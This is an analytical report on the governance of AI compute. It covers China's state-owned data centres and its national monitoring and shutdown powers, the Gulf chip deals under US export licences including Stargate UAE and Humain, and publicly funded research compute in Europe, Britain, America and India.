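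Use has probably risen since then, because demand has grown fast. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reports that China's AI models processed more than 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier. In Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026), Cao Zhiguang, an executive at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, says that better scheduling raised use across a network from under 50% to full load. However, he was describing his own company's system, and one network's success is weak evidence about half-empty centres in other provinces.

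Official statements about the network in 2026 give its capacity but no comparable national rate of use. Any such rate would need a careful definition. For example, the reporting rules for a city platform in Xiamen define a centre's "utilisation" as the share of its capacity that customers have rented, so a fully rented centre would report 100% even if its customers left the chips idle.

### State ownership or scarce chips?

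Chip shortages have hurt private owners too, so these figures alone don't show that state ownership slows AI development. Yang (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*, reports that Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company wanted more GPUs but for a long time could not buy them. US export controls were one reason for the shortage. The US government has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, but shipments to China had not begun by June 2026, according to Bloomberg.

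Two differences between state and private owners probably explain why some chips stood idle during a shortage. First, private companies have their own models and customers, so they know roughly how much capacity they need and where, while a local government that wants a data centre has to guess. Second, state telecom companies rely mostly on Chinese chips. Yang of Omdia says their AI data centres are less well used than competitors' Nvidia-based ones because moving work away from CUDA is complex and slow.

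The second difference results partly from ownership, since the government can choose what its own companies buy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed. Private owners had more freedom, but the *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

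A fair test would compare state and private data centres with the same chips, province and access to customers, but no such comparison seems to exist. If state centres with Nvidia chips were as busy as Alibaba's, the type of chip would explain most of the gap in use, and that gap would shrink as Chinese software improved. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in May 2026 and called for domestic hardware and software to go from "usable" to "easy to use".

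China's best-known models were mostly trained on privately owned chips, such as the Nvidia chips that Alibaba and ByteDance used in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. These were a tiny part of the country's compute, but they were all the same type and sat in one cluster. Such a cluster can be more useful to a developer than a far larger number of mixed chips spread over several provinces.

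State-owned machines can train large models too. China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, though its models are much less widely used than Alibaba's or DeepSeek's. So far, the state has sped up Chinese AI more by providing cheap power, fibre and buildings than through the clusters it owns. That could change as Chinese chips such as Huawei's improve, especially if private developers still cannot buy enough Nvidia chips.

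### What the monitoring system records

The national monitoring system runs at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. In June 2026, Wang and Wu reported that it covered 1.37 million petaflops, about 72% of China's AI computing capacity. In August, Science and Technology Daily put the share at about 70%.

The system covers the ten clusters and some places outside the hubs, but it must miss at least about a tenth of the capacity inside the hubs. The hubs have over 1.5 million petaflops, more than 80% of the national total, and the whole system covers less than that. Nobody has published a list of the missing data centres. If they include the private clusters where Alibaba or DeepSeek trains models, the gap matters much more for oversight than its size suggests.

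Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, describes the system as the network's "eyes" and says it provides data on distribution, workload and utilisation. A scheduler needs this data to send a job to a free machine. Public accounts of the system, including Deng's, do not mention the names of models, the data used to train them or their abilities.

Local systems can collect more detail. The Xiamen Municipal Government's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) lists every item that data centres send to the city's scheduling platform. The table compares the platform with the national system and two other schemes.

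| System | Status | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| National monitoring system | Operating, about 72% of AI capacity | Distribution, workload, utilisation |
| Xiamen's city platform | Reporting rules issued in November 2025 | Make and model of each chip, customers' names, their hourly use, contracts |
| Regional interconnection nodes | Under construction | Business information on capacity, scheduling and applications |
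| Guangxi trade association's standard | Draft, April 2026 | Also the type, priority and running time of each task |

Xiamen's rules come closest to showing what customers are doing. Each data centre reports every customer's name and registration number, and how much of its capacity uses Chinese or Nvidia chips. It also reports how hard the customer's GPUs, memory and network connection are working in each hour of the day. A separate form lists each contract's price and dates and assigns it to one of 13 uses, such as transport, medicine or finance. Developing general-purpose models is not one of these uses, and there is no field for a model's name or size.

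An official in Xiamen, like CoreWeave, could guess from such data that a customer was training a large model, but could not tell whether the model was dangerous. Unlike CoreWeave, Xiamen's government receives this data from many hosts, so it could notice a developer that had split its work among several data centres in the city.

The other two schemes are less reliable guides to what happens in practice. Guangxi E-Commerce Enterprise Federation's *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026) is a working draft from a minor association, and its English title mistakenly refers to clinical examinations. The plan for regional nodes is a better guide because provincial telecom regulators will run the monitoring systems and send the results to a national node. But the "business information" they collect could be anything from a sales total to a description of each job.

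Coverage should soon increase, as the industry ministry wants automated monitoring of all 31 provincial-level regions and the most important computing companies by the end of 2026 (Wang and Sun, 2026, *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*). The ministry's system uses a different platform from Pengcheng's, so a data centre may have to report to more than one. In Shanghai, suppliers that want to join the city's platform must report the type and scale of their compute (Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration, 2026, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*). Applying is voluntary, so a developer that has private chips and doesn't want to sell capacity has little reason to do it.

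The government learns about models mainly from developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules apply whether the developer owns its chips, rents them from China Mobile or trained the model in Malaysia. They let officials see a model before its public launch, while the monitoring systems could in principle alert them to a large training run months earlier. Combining information from both would give the state an unusually full view of AI development, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

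### Who can switch the machines off

China's government can make its state-owned operators shut down their machines by issuing a legal order as their regulator, or by instructing their managers as their controlling owner. The state and the Communist Party appoint those managers. When the government acts as owner, it doesn't need a breach of contract or a finding of harm, and the public may never hear of the instruction. The telecom companies also run the country's main networks, so they can cut off private data centres from their users. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months.

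The government has other powers over private owners. Under the 2023 rules, regulators can order a company that breaks the law to suspend its generative AI service if the company fails to correct the problem or the case is serious. China Electronics News (2026) reports that the industry ministry also plans to inspect the energy use of computing facilities in 2026 and 2027. These inspections concern efficiency, but they also bring officials to private sites.

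Cutting off electricity is probably the most effective way to stop an uncooperative owner. In June 2021, Sichuan's provincial government told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines. The miners owned their computers but could not run them without power from suppliers that followed the government's orders. An AI cluster needs far more electricity in one place than most mines did, so it would be even harder to move or hide.

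China is not publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run, on state or private machines. The closest example involving AI models may be from the national university entrance exam in June 2025, when several private companies temporarily disabled chatbot features that could recognise photographs of exam questions. The companies compete with each other but imposed the restrictions at about the same time. It is unclear whether they were ordered to or did so on their own initiative.

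Owning the machines therefore seems to help the Chinese government use its existing powers faster and more secretly. It also lets officials give the chips to someone else after closing a data centre, which a regulator cannot easily do when it closes a private one. Ownership adds less power in China than it would in a country where private companies could challenge an order in independent courts. But it can make a local government less willing to close a data centre, because the government would lose its investment.

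The scheduling network could allow more precise control than a power cut. If customers came to depend on it for capacity, its operators could refuse one developer's jobs everywhere at once while still running everyone else's. At present, a developer can avoid the network by using its own chips or renting directly from a host. Neither the network nor state ownership of data centres would help recall a model after its developer has released it. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, and people run copies on machines all over the world.

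## Gulf state companies buying chips under American licences

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money, land and energy for very large AI data centres, but they need American permission to buy the chips. In Abu Dhabi, the company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, plans several gigawatts. Little of this capacity was working in late 2026. Builders had finished the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE but had not yet put them into service. Iranian attacks on other data centres in the region had made Emirati officials rethink the rest.

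### What exists and what is only planned

The US and UAE governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025, with Stargate UAE as its first phase (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). G42 is building the $30 billion cluster, and the partners announced that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. It is unclear who will own all the chips, since both G42 and Oracle have had American approval to import some.

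G42 is hard to classify as state or private. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Humain is easier to classify because the Saudi Public Investment Fund owns 51% and the state oil company Aramco owns 49% (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)).

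| Project | Planned capacity | Tenant | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | OpenAI | Two buildings for 200 MW finished, commissioning beginning |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | – | Officials reconsidering the sites |
| Humain at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Nebius, a neocloud | First 100 MW under construction |
| Humain at Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, perhaps 200 MW | – | Out to tender in October |
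| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | An unnamed US customer for 50 MW | First chips due in the fourth quarter |

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the two buildings are finished. The UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026 in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, but the buildings' capacity matches the 200 megawatts that the ambassador had forecast. The Saudi entries come from four 2026 articles: MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*.

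Humain already offers an Arabic chatbot, so it must own or rent some working machines, but it has recently announced targets instead of its current operating capacity. It aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the company planned more than 6 gigawatts, probably by a later date.

Humain's loans are small compared with these targets. In January a state infrastructure fund offered up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts, or $4.8 million per megawatt. In November it signed an agreement for the first $667 million. New Carlisle, the Anthropic-Amazon site, cost about $32 million per megawatt including chips. Humain will therefore need far more capital, or tenants that bring their own chips.

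### From licences to a list of approved buyers

In October 2025, after the UAE had agreed to invest an undisclosed sum in America, the United States approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42 (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025)). G42 and Humain had to wait until 19 November, when the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's best chips at the time (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

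A GB300 has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100, so each allowance equalled roughly 80,000 H100s. That is about the size of Huawei's site at Horinger and less than 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Each allowance was also a small part of what the governments had discussed. An article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts the ceiling for the whole UAE at 500,000 Nvidia chips a year from 2025 to 2027.

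G42's allowance of 35,000 GPUs would not have filled even the first two buildings. Humain expects to run about 27,000 GPUs on 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate of 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, G42's allowance would need 109 megawatts, and the full gigawatt could power around 320,000 GPUs.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely replaced this system for the UAE. It moved the country into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most favourable treatment under American export rules, and listed organisations that can receive advanced chips without a licence. These include G42, its cloud business Core42, and American companies in the UAE such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The 35,000-chip limit therefore presumably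 no longer restricts what G42 can buy.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* says that the underlying controls remain and that BIS must approve recipients by name, although some press coverage gave the impression that chips could now go to anyone in the UAE. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) adds that the approval must cover every end user as well as the company that takes delivery. G42 can therefore buy chips freely, but only for approved end users. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain presumably still needs licences.

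### What the conditions require

The Commerce Department says the November approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that BIS monitors, but the department has not published them. According to Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, people who spoke to Bloomberg about the approvals declined to describe the security conditions. Most of what is known comes from G42 and the Emirati government, which want to reassure Washington, and concerns G42 much more than Humain.

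G42 keeps American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. In a statement on its plans for monitoring them, G42 lists staff screening, continuous logging, controls on physical and network access, and the separation of regulated machines from others. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) promises regular audits, outside validation and "active oversight" by both governments. Semafor reports that G42 also bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres and uses only Western hardware.

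A second system would let American officials watch the chips more directly. In February 2026, G42 announced plans to build a "common operating picture" that would continuously verify where each chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorised. It also plans to track computing work cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that this was a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

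After a meeting in March, the State Department said the Regulated Technology Environment was already operational but that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The Emirati embassy now calls the common operating picture a pilot that gives American partners a real-time view. Officials can probably rely on the environment's access controls today, but much less on the live tracking that the common operating picture is meant to provide.

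These measures are meant to keep chips and computing time away from China, and they would reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. Semafor reports that G42 can detect changes in computing load that suggest a customer is training a very large model, which is about as much as CoreWeave could infer from its own records. The public descriptions do not mention tests of the models themselves, so OpenAI and its evaluators would have to run any such tests at Stargate UAE.

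In return, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of OpenAI's Stargate venture. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. If it does, at least half the capacity that the deal creates will be on American soil. But when chips are scarce, the UAE's money and buildings cannot replace the chips that go to Abu Dhabi.

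### Did state money speed construction?

G42 finished the two buildings about 19 months after the May 2025 ceremony. That is somewhat less than the two-year benchmark SpaceX cites for a site half the size, though G42 must still commission them.

State backing probably helped most with securing electricity and continuing construction during the war with Iran. At full size, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's present demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Few private developers could get a national grid planned around them. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that state-backed companies also kept building through the war, after taking steps to protect their workers. Lenders or insurers might have made a private developer stop.

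Humain shows that state capital is not enough to build large data centres quickly. It launched in the same month and has a richer state behind it than G42 does, yet 17 months later one of its large sites was still out to tender and another had only just begun construction. G42 had the advantage of owning Khazna, an established data-centre builder, while Humain was new.

G42 waited about six months for its licences, from the May 2025 agreement to the November approval. The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, before the buildings at Stargate UAE were finished, so the wait probably delayed that site little or not at all. It may have delayed work elsewhere more, because G42 could have put chips into its existing data centres. During the wait, G42 built up capacity in the United States and turned to other American chipmakers, such as AMD and Cerebras.

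Ownership affected who got chips first. American companies received approval to install them in the UAE about six weeks before G42 did, although the risk of theft was much the same. The difference was that American law applied directly to the American companies.

### The attacks of March 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported on 11 September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

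Cloud companies usually protect customers from outages by dividing a region into several groups of data centres, far enough apart that a fire or a power failure affects only one. This works less well in a war, when an enemy can hit several groups on the same day. Customers that kept copies of their data and software on another continent could move their work, but those that had to keep data in the country had fewer options. A developer such as OpenAI could run its models elsewhere if it had enough spare chips.

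In April Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The partnership that gave the UAE access to American chips may therefore have made the site a target.

Emirati officials are considering replacing the single campus with a network of smaller sites, with some buildings underground or inside mountains and air defences around them. They expect to finish the first phase roughly as planned. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under review.

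Spreading the chips out would make losing any one site less serious, but it would make very large training runs harder. It would also make the chips harder to monitor from outside, because satellites can spot a campus of 26 square kilometres but not a hall inside a mountain. American officials would then depend more on G42's own records and on in-person audits.

### Who could stop the machines

Several parties could interrupt Stargate UAE, at very different speeds.

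| Who | What they could do | How soon it would work |
|---|---|---|
| G42 or the Emirati government | Cut the power or close the site | Within hours |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Stop the software or block access | Within hours |
| US government, through OpenAI and Oracle | Order them to stop | As soon as they complied |
| US government, through export rules | Remove G42 from the approved list | At once for new chips, slowly for installed ones |
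| Nvidia and other suppliers | Withhold spare parts and software updates | Over months or years |

A ban on spare parts would reduce a cluster's capacity slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Even if every fault ruined a chip, the cluster would lose only about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. A lack of software fixes or network parts could disrupt a cluster sooner, but an operator could keep much of it running for a long time without American help.

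Export rules are also poorly suited to shutting down chips that have already arrived, and in May 2026 BIS let even unlicensed chips keep running. American power over Stargate UAE depends much more on the site's two American operators than on export rules. Humain's sites may have no American operator. If so, Washington's quickest options there would be to threaten to withhold future chips or to order American tenants to leave.

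Such a cluster is "sovereign" in some senses but not others. The UAE can veto what happens there because it can physically exclude anyone from a site on its own territory, which is the right that Hart and Moore equate with ownership. But its alternatives are limited, because it cannot admit a new user without American approval, resell the chips freely or make replacements.

That veto might be hard to use. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If those agencies came to rely on OpenAI's models, a shutdown would hurt the UAE too, and OpenAI could withdraw the service without touching the building. The arrangement also revives an old worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that can require American companies, including Oracle and OpenAI, to hand over customer data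 they hold abroad. Semafor traces G42's secure systems partly to that law.

Humain has more control over who runs its machines, but it also buys its chips from Nvidia under American conditions. Both countries have gained some control over a valuable resource, and perhaps some bargaining power in Washington. Neither could build a comparable cluster if the United States refused to supply the chips.

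### Do the exports extend American oversight or weaken it?

Supporters argue that the exports extend American rules abroad. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the November approvals as a regulatory precedent for such deals. Mohammed Soliman, a fellow at the institute whom the Emirati embassy quotes, expects Gulf data centres aligned with American firms to help those firms compete with China across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. G42 ended its business with Chinese companies in 2023, before it got these chips, and BIS now approves its end users by name. American officials have known far less about who uses the chips at the Malaysian and Singaporean hosts that rent to Chinese developers.

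Critics compare putting the chips in the Gulf with putting them in Texas, where they would be subject to American courts and inspectors without any agreement with a foreign government, and would be out of range of Iranian drones. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its security risks. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the rule also promises favourable review of exports involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family.

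That connection makes the secrecy of the security conditions harder to defend, though it does not prove that the administration relaxed the rule for private gain. BIS also gave reasons for the July rule that had little to do with chip security, including the UAE's help in the war with Iran. If the UAE got its status for diplomatic reasons, officials may hesitate to withdraw it over a failed audit. OpenAI's tenancy at Stargate UAE also makes withdrawal harder, because closing the site would take capacity away from a leading American developer.

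Supporters of the sales have the better argument if the Gulf states would otherwise have bought comparable chips from someone else, but Huawei makes too few to supply gigawatts of computing capacity abroad. For now, most of these chips would probably otherwise go to data centres in the United States or allied countries, where American oversight would usually be at least as strong. The case for sending them to the Gulf therefore depends mainly on the region's money and electricity, and on how well audits work there. Neither government has published the results of an audit.

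## Publicly funded research compute in Europe, Britain, America and India

Governments also pay for AI compute that universities, public laboratories and small companies can use. Public bodies in Europe, Britain and America own some of the machines, while India pays part of the rent on privately owned chips. Public capacity has grown quickly since 2019, but private capacity has grown much faster. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 40 times as much compute as El Capitan, one of the largest public machines, can supply. Researchers who get publicly funded computing time tell the operator much more about their work than a commercial tenant would.

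### How the public share fell

In 2019 the most powerful AI machine in the world was Summit, which the US Department of Energy built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for scientific research. By early 2025 the most powerful was xAI's Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines from those years. Machines owned by governments and universities provided about 60% of the total performance in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from just under 40% to about 80%, and machines with mixed ownership or funding made up the rest. Figures that put the public share at 20% in 2025 include the mixed machines.

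The researchers searched the web, used a language model to pick out machine names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They counted a machine only if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI machine. In March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100s, so an ordinary university cluster was too small to be included. They classed a machine as private if a company owned it, so a China Mobile data centre would presumably count as private even though the Chinese state controls the company.

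The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments publish details of their machines more readily than companies do. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, for example, and none of Apple's. Public machines made up 15% of the capacity in the dataset in early 2025. If the dataset included every public machine, their share of world capacity would have been 15% of 10–20%, or 1.5–3%. The real share was probably somewhat higher, because some public machines are secret or too small to be included, but it was very likely well below 15%.

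Epoch AI estimates that total private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and total public capacity 1.8-fold. Starting with 40 units of private capacity and 60 of public capacity, six years of growth would give:

- private: 40 × 2.7⁶ ≈ 15,500
- public: 60 × 1.8⁶ ≈ 2,040

The public share would then be about 12%, so the calculation exaggerates the fall. Rounding explains much of the difference, because small errors compound over six years. Growth rates of 2.66 and 1.84, which round to the same figures, would give a public share of about 14%. The published rates also describe the trend over the whole period, so they may not exactly match the change between the first and last years. The calculation also leaves out the mixed machines.

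Epoch AI's newer ownership estimates do not list public bodies separately, so they give no later figure for the public share. El Capitan, Germany's JUPITER and Britain's Isambard-AI, three of the best-known public machines, together have about 73,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.4% of the world total at the end of 2025.

### Machines that the public owns

The JUPITER supercomputer opened in September 2025 at Jülich, in western Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER Launching Europe's Exascale Era* (2025). Each chip has about the same rated speed as an H100. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries, owns the machine, and the Jülich research centre runs it. The EU paid half of the €500 million cost. Germany's federal research ministry paid a quarter, as insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER*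 (2025) reports, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest.

That price is low, at about €21,000 ($24,000) per chip, compared with about $50,000 per H100-equivalent at the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. Heise's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* explains that the price includes the data centre and electricity for the following years. If JUPITER runs for five years at 90% of capacity, each GPU-hour will cost the public about €0.53 (60 US cents). Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get larger discounts on hardware, so a government that bought many more chips might pay more per chip.

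EuroHPC also runs 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC JU puts the investment at €2.6 billion. Thirteen "antennas" help users in other places get access to an AI Factory. Britain has one antenna, for which EuroHPC offered up to €5 million over three years (DSIT's *Apply to become an AI Factory Antenna*, 2025). The AI Factory at Jülich has its own funding of about €55 million and a separate inference module, JARVIS (JARA's *Europe’s AI Booster*).

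Britain's largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 GH200 chips and cost £225 million. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, a national pool that the government has promised to expand twentyfold by 2030. The expanded pool would be equivalent to roughly 110,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, about as many chips as Google is renting from SpaceX.

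In the United States, the Department of Energy's national laboratories own the largest public supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, cost about $600 million and is used mainly for nuclear weapons research. President Trump started the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the laboratories' computers, data and AI models into one platform for science. His order set a target of August 2026 for a first working demonstration.

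The laboratories' newest projects depend more on private capital. In October 2025 the department announced that Argonne National Laboratory would work with Nvidia and Oracle on two systems. Equinox, due in the first half of 2026, would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, due later, would have 100,000. In a similar $1 billion partnership with AMD at Oak Ridge, the department hosts the machines, the companies supply the machines and much of the capital, and the two sides share the computing power. A laboratory in such a partnership gets chips sooner than it could with its own budget, but it no longer has sole control over how all of them are used.

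### Paying for time on other people's machines

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers that belong to many organisations. In January 2023, a government task force proposed that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, using machines at universities and national laboratories as well as donations from companies. By late 2025 the pilot had supported more than 600 projects. The foundation was then looking for an organisation to run a permanent version, for up to $35 million over five years, but Congress had not passed a law to establish the full programme.

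Public money therefore buys only part of NAIRR's compute. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia $30 million in computing and software. At $3 per GPU-hour, the two donations would cover the rent of at most about 1,900 GPUs for a year. Researchers did not have to wait for a new machine, but the companies can decide not to renew the donations.

India relies much more on private owners. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, including 45.6 billion (about $500 million) for compute. Cloud companies offer GPUs at prices set through competitive bidding, and the government pays up to 40% of users' bills. By the end of 2025 companies had committed about 38,000 GPUs, and in February 2026 the government announced 20,000 more. These figures cover chips that the companies have agreed to offer, so they do not measure how many chips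 subsidised users are running at any time.

Users paid about 65 rupees, or 70 US cents, per GPU-hour on average. If the subsidy covered the full 40%, the providers' own price was about $1.20, below the $1.50 estimated above for CoreWeave. So competition and cheaper chips probably did as much as the subsidy to keep the price down. India's compute budget could cover a 40% subsidy on 38,000 GPUs for about three years, even if users ran them around the clock.

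India also gave some developers large allocations. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, got 4,096 H100s, more than a tenth of the 38,000 GPUs, for six months to build Indian language models. If all of them ran constantly at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Sarvam's published models probably needed much less. Still, the allocation shows that a government can pay for a large training run without owning any chips.

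The drawback of renting is that when a contract ends, India would have to persuade companies to offer chips again, perhaps when foreign customers were willing to pay several times as much. Jülich can decide each year how to divide JUPITER's time, and a rise in market rents does not affect it much. But India can switch to newer chips, while Germany will have JUPITER's 2025 hardware until it can afford to replace it.

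### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's next project is much larger and gives private companies a bigger role. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which it described as led by industry (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each. The smaller sites could start with 25,000 (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*).

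The advertised total is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. DW (2026) converts this to $34 billion, which is less than Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the public money is not yet certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) says that the EU has committed €1 billion and that another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Member states must at least match both sums.

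Governments promise to buy computing time once the machines are running, but they will not pay to build the sites. The consortium can use that promise to raise money, much as CoreWeave borrows against its customers' contracts. At each site, the EU can buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of that site's computing equipment. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU could promise up to €510 million, and the participating states would have to promise at least as much.

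The consortium will need other customers for the remaining computing time, which may include American hyperscalers. The tender lets such companies act as early "anchor customers" and run their own services outside the EU's sovereignty conditions. Bidders that depend on a few large customers must explain how they will attract others over time. Open Future, a European think tank, objects that the companies most able to use a gigafactory's full capacity are those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. This objection is strong for the first few years, when European demand will probably be lowest.

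The bids so far show who the private partners might be. Nokia, the telecom company Telia, the neoclouds Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage maker Skeleton have formed a group to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). Nscale still had to find financing for its large contract with Anthropic. Portugal is backing a site at Sines through its state development bank. It has offered up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). Together, that would be at most a tenth of the €4–5 billion that the European Commission expects a gigafactory to cost.

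EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October it moved the date to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that no bids had arrived. That alone is weak evidence of poor demand, since bidders for large contracts usually wait until the last days. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept the December date for the larger ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to approve their budgets. Delays in public funding were therefore holding up private investment.

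EuroHPC originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Even without more delays, most would not open until the second half of 2028.

### From application to final report

A researcher who wants to use a public machine usually has to win an allocation, which is a fixed number of GPU-hours to use by a certain date, whereas a company that rents chips from CoreWeave signs a contract and pays. EuroHPC's procedure for small companies is typical. Suppose a start-up with five employees wants to train a filter that catches dangerous chatbot answers. If it uses 64 GPUs for four weeks, it needs 64 × 24 × 28, or about 43,000 GPU-hours.

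The start-up applies online and describes its model, data, software and goal. EuroHPC's Fast Lane route covers requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Staff check that the company is eligible and that its software will run on the machine, and they normally decide within days. For larger requests, outside experts also score the project's quality and likely benefits.

If EuroHPC accepts the project, the start-up gets 43,000 free GPU-hours, enough to run 64 chips for four weeks. It has to submit each job to a queue rather than keep the chips for the whole period. Scheduling software ranks the jobs by their size, their waiting time and how much of its quota each project has used. Public machines commonly limit a job to 24 hours, so the start-up has to save its work each day and join the queue again. If each of its 28 jobs waits six hours, the project takes five weeks instead of four.

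At the end, the start-up reports to EuroHPC on what it did and how it used the time. Unused hours expire, and the start-up has to apply again if it wants to continue. In India, a company with the same project would pay about $31,000 at the average subsidised price and would not have to share a queue in this way. A small customer on the open market would pay about $129,000 at $3 an hour.

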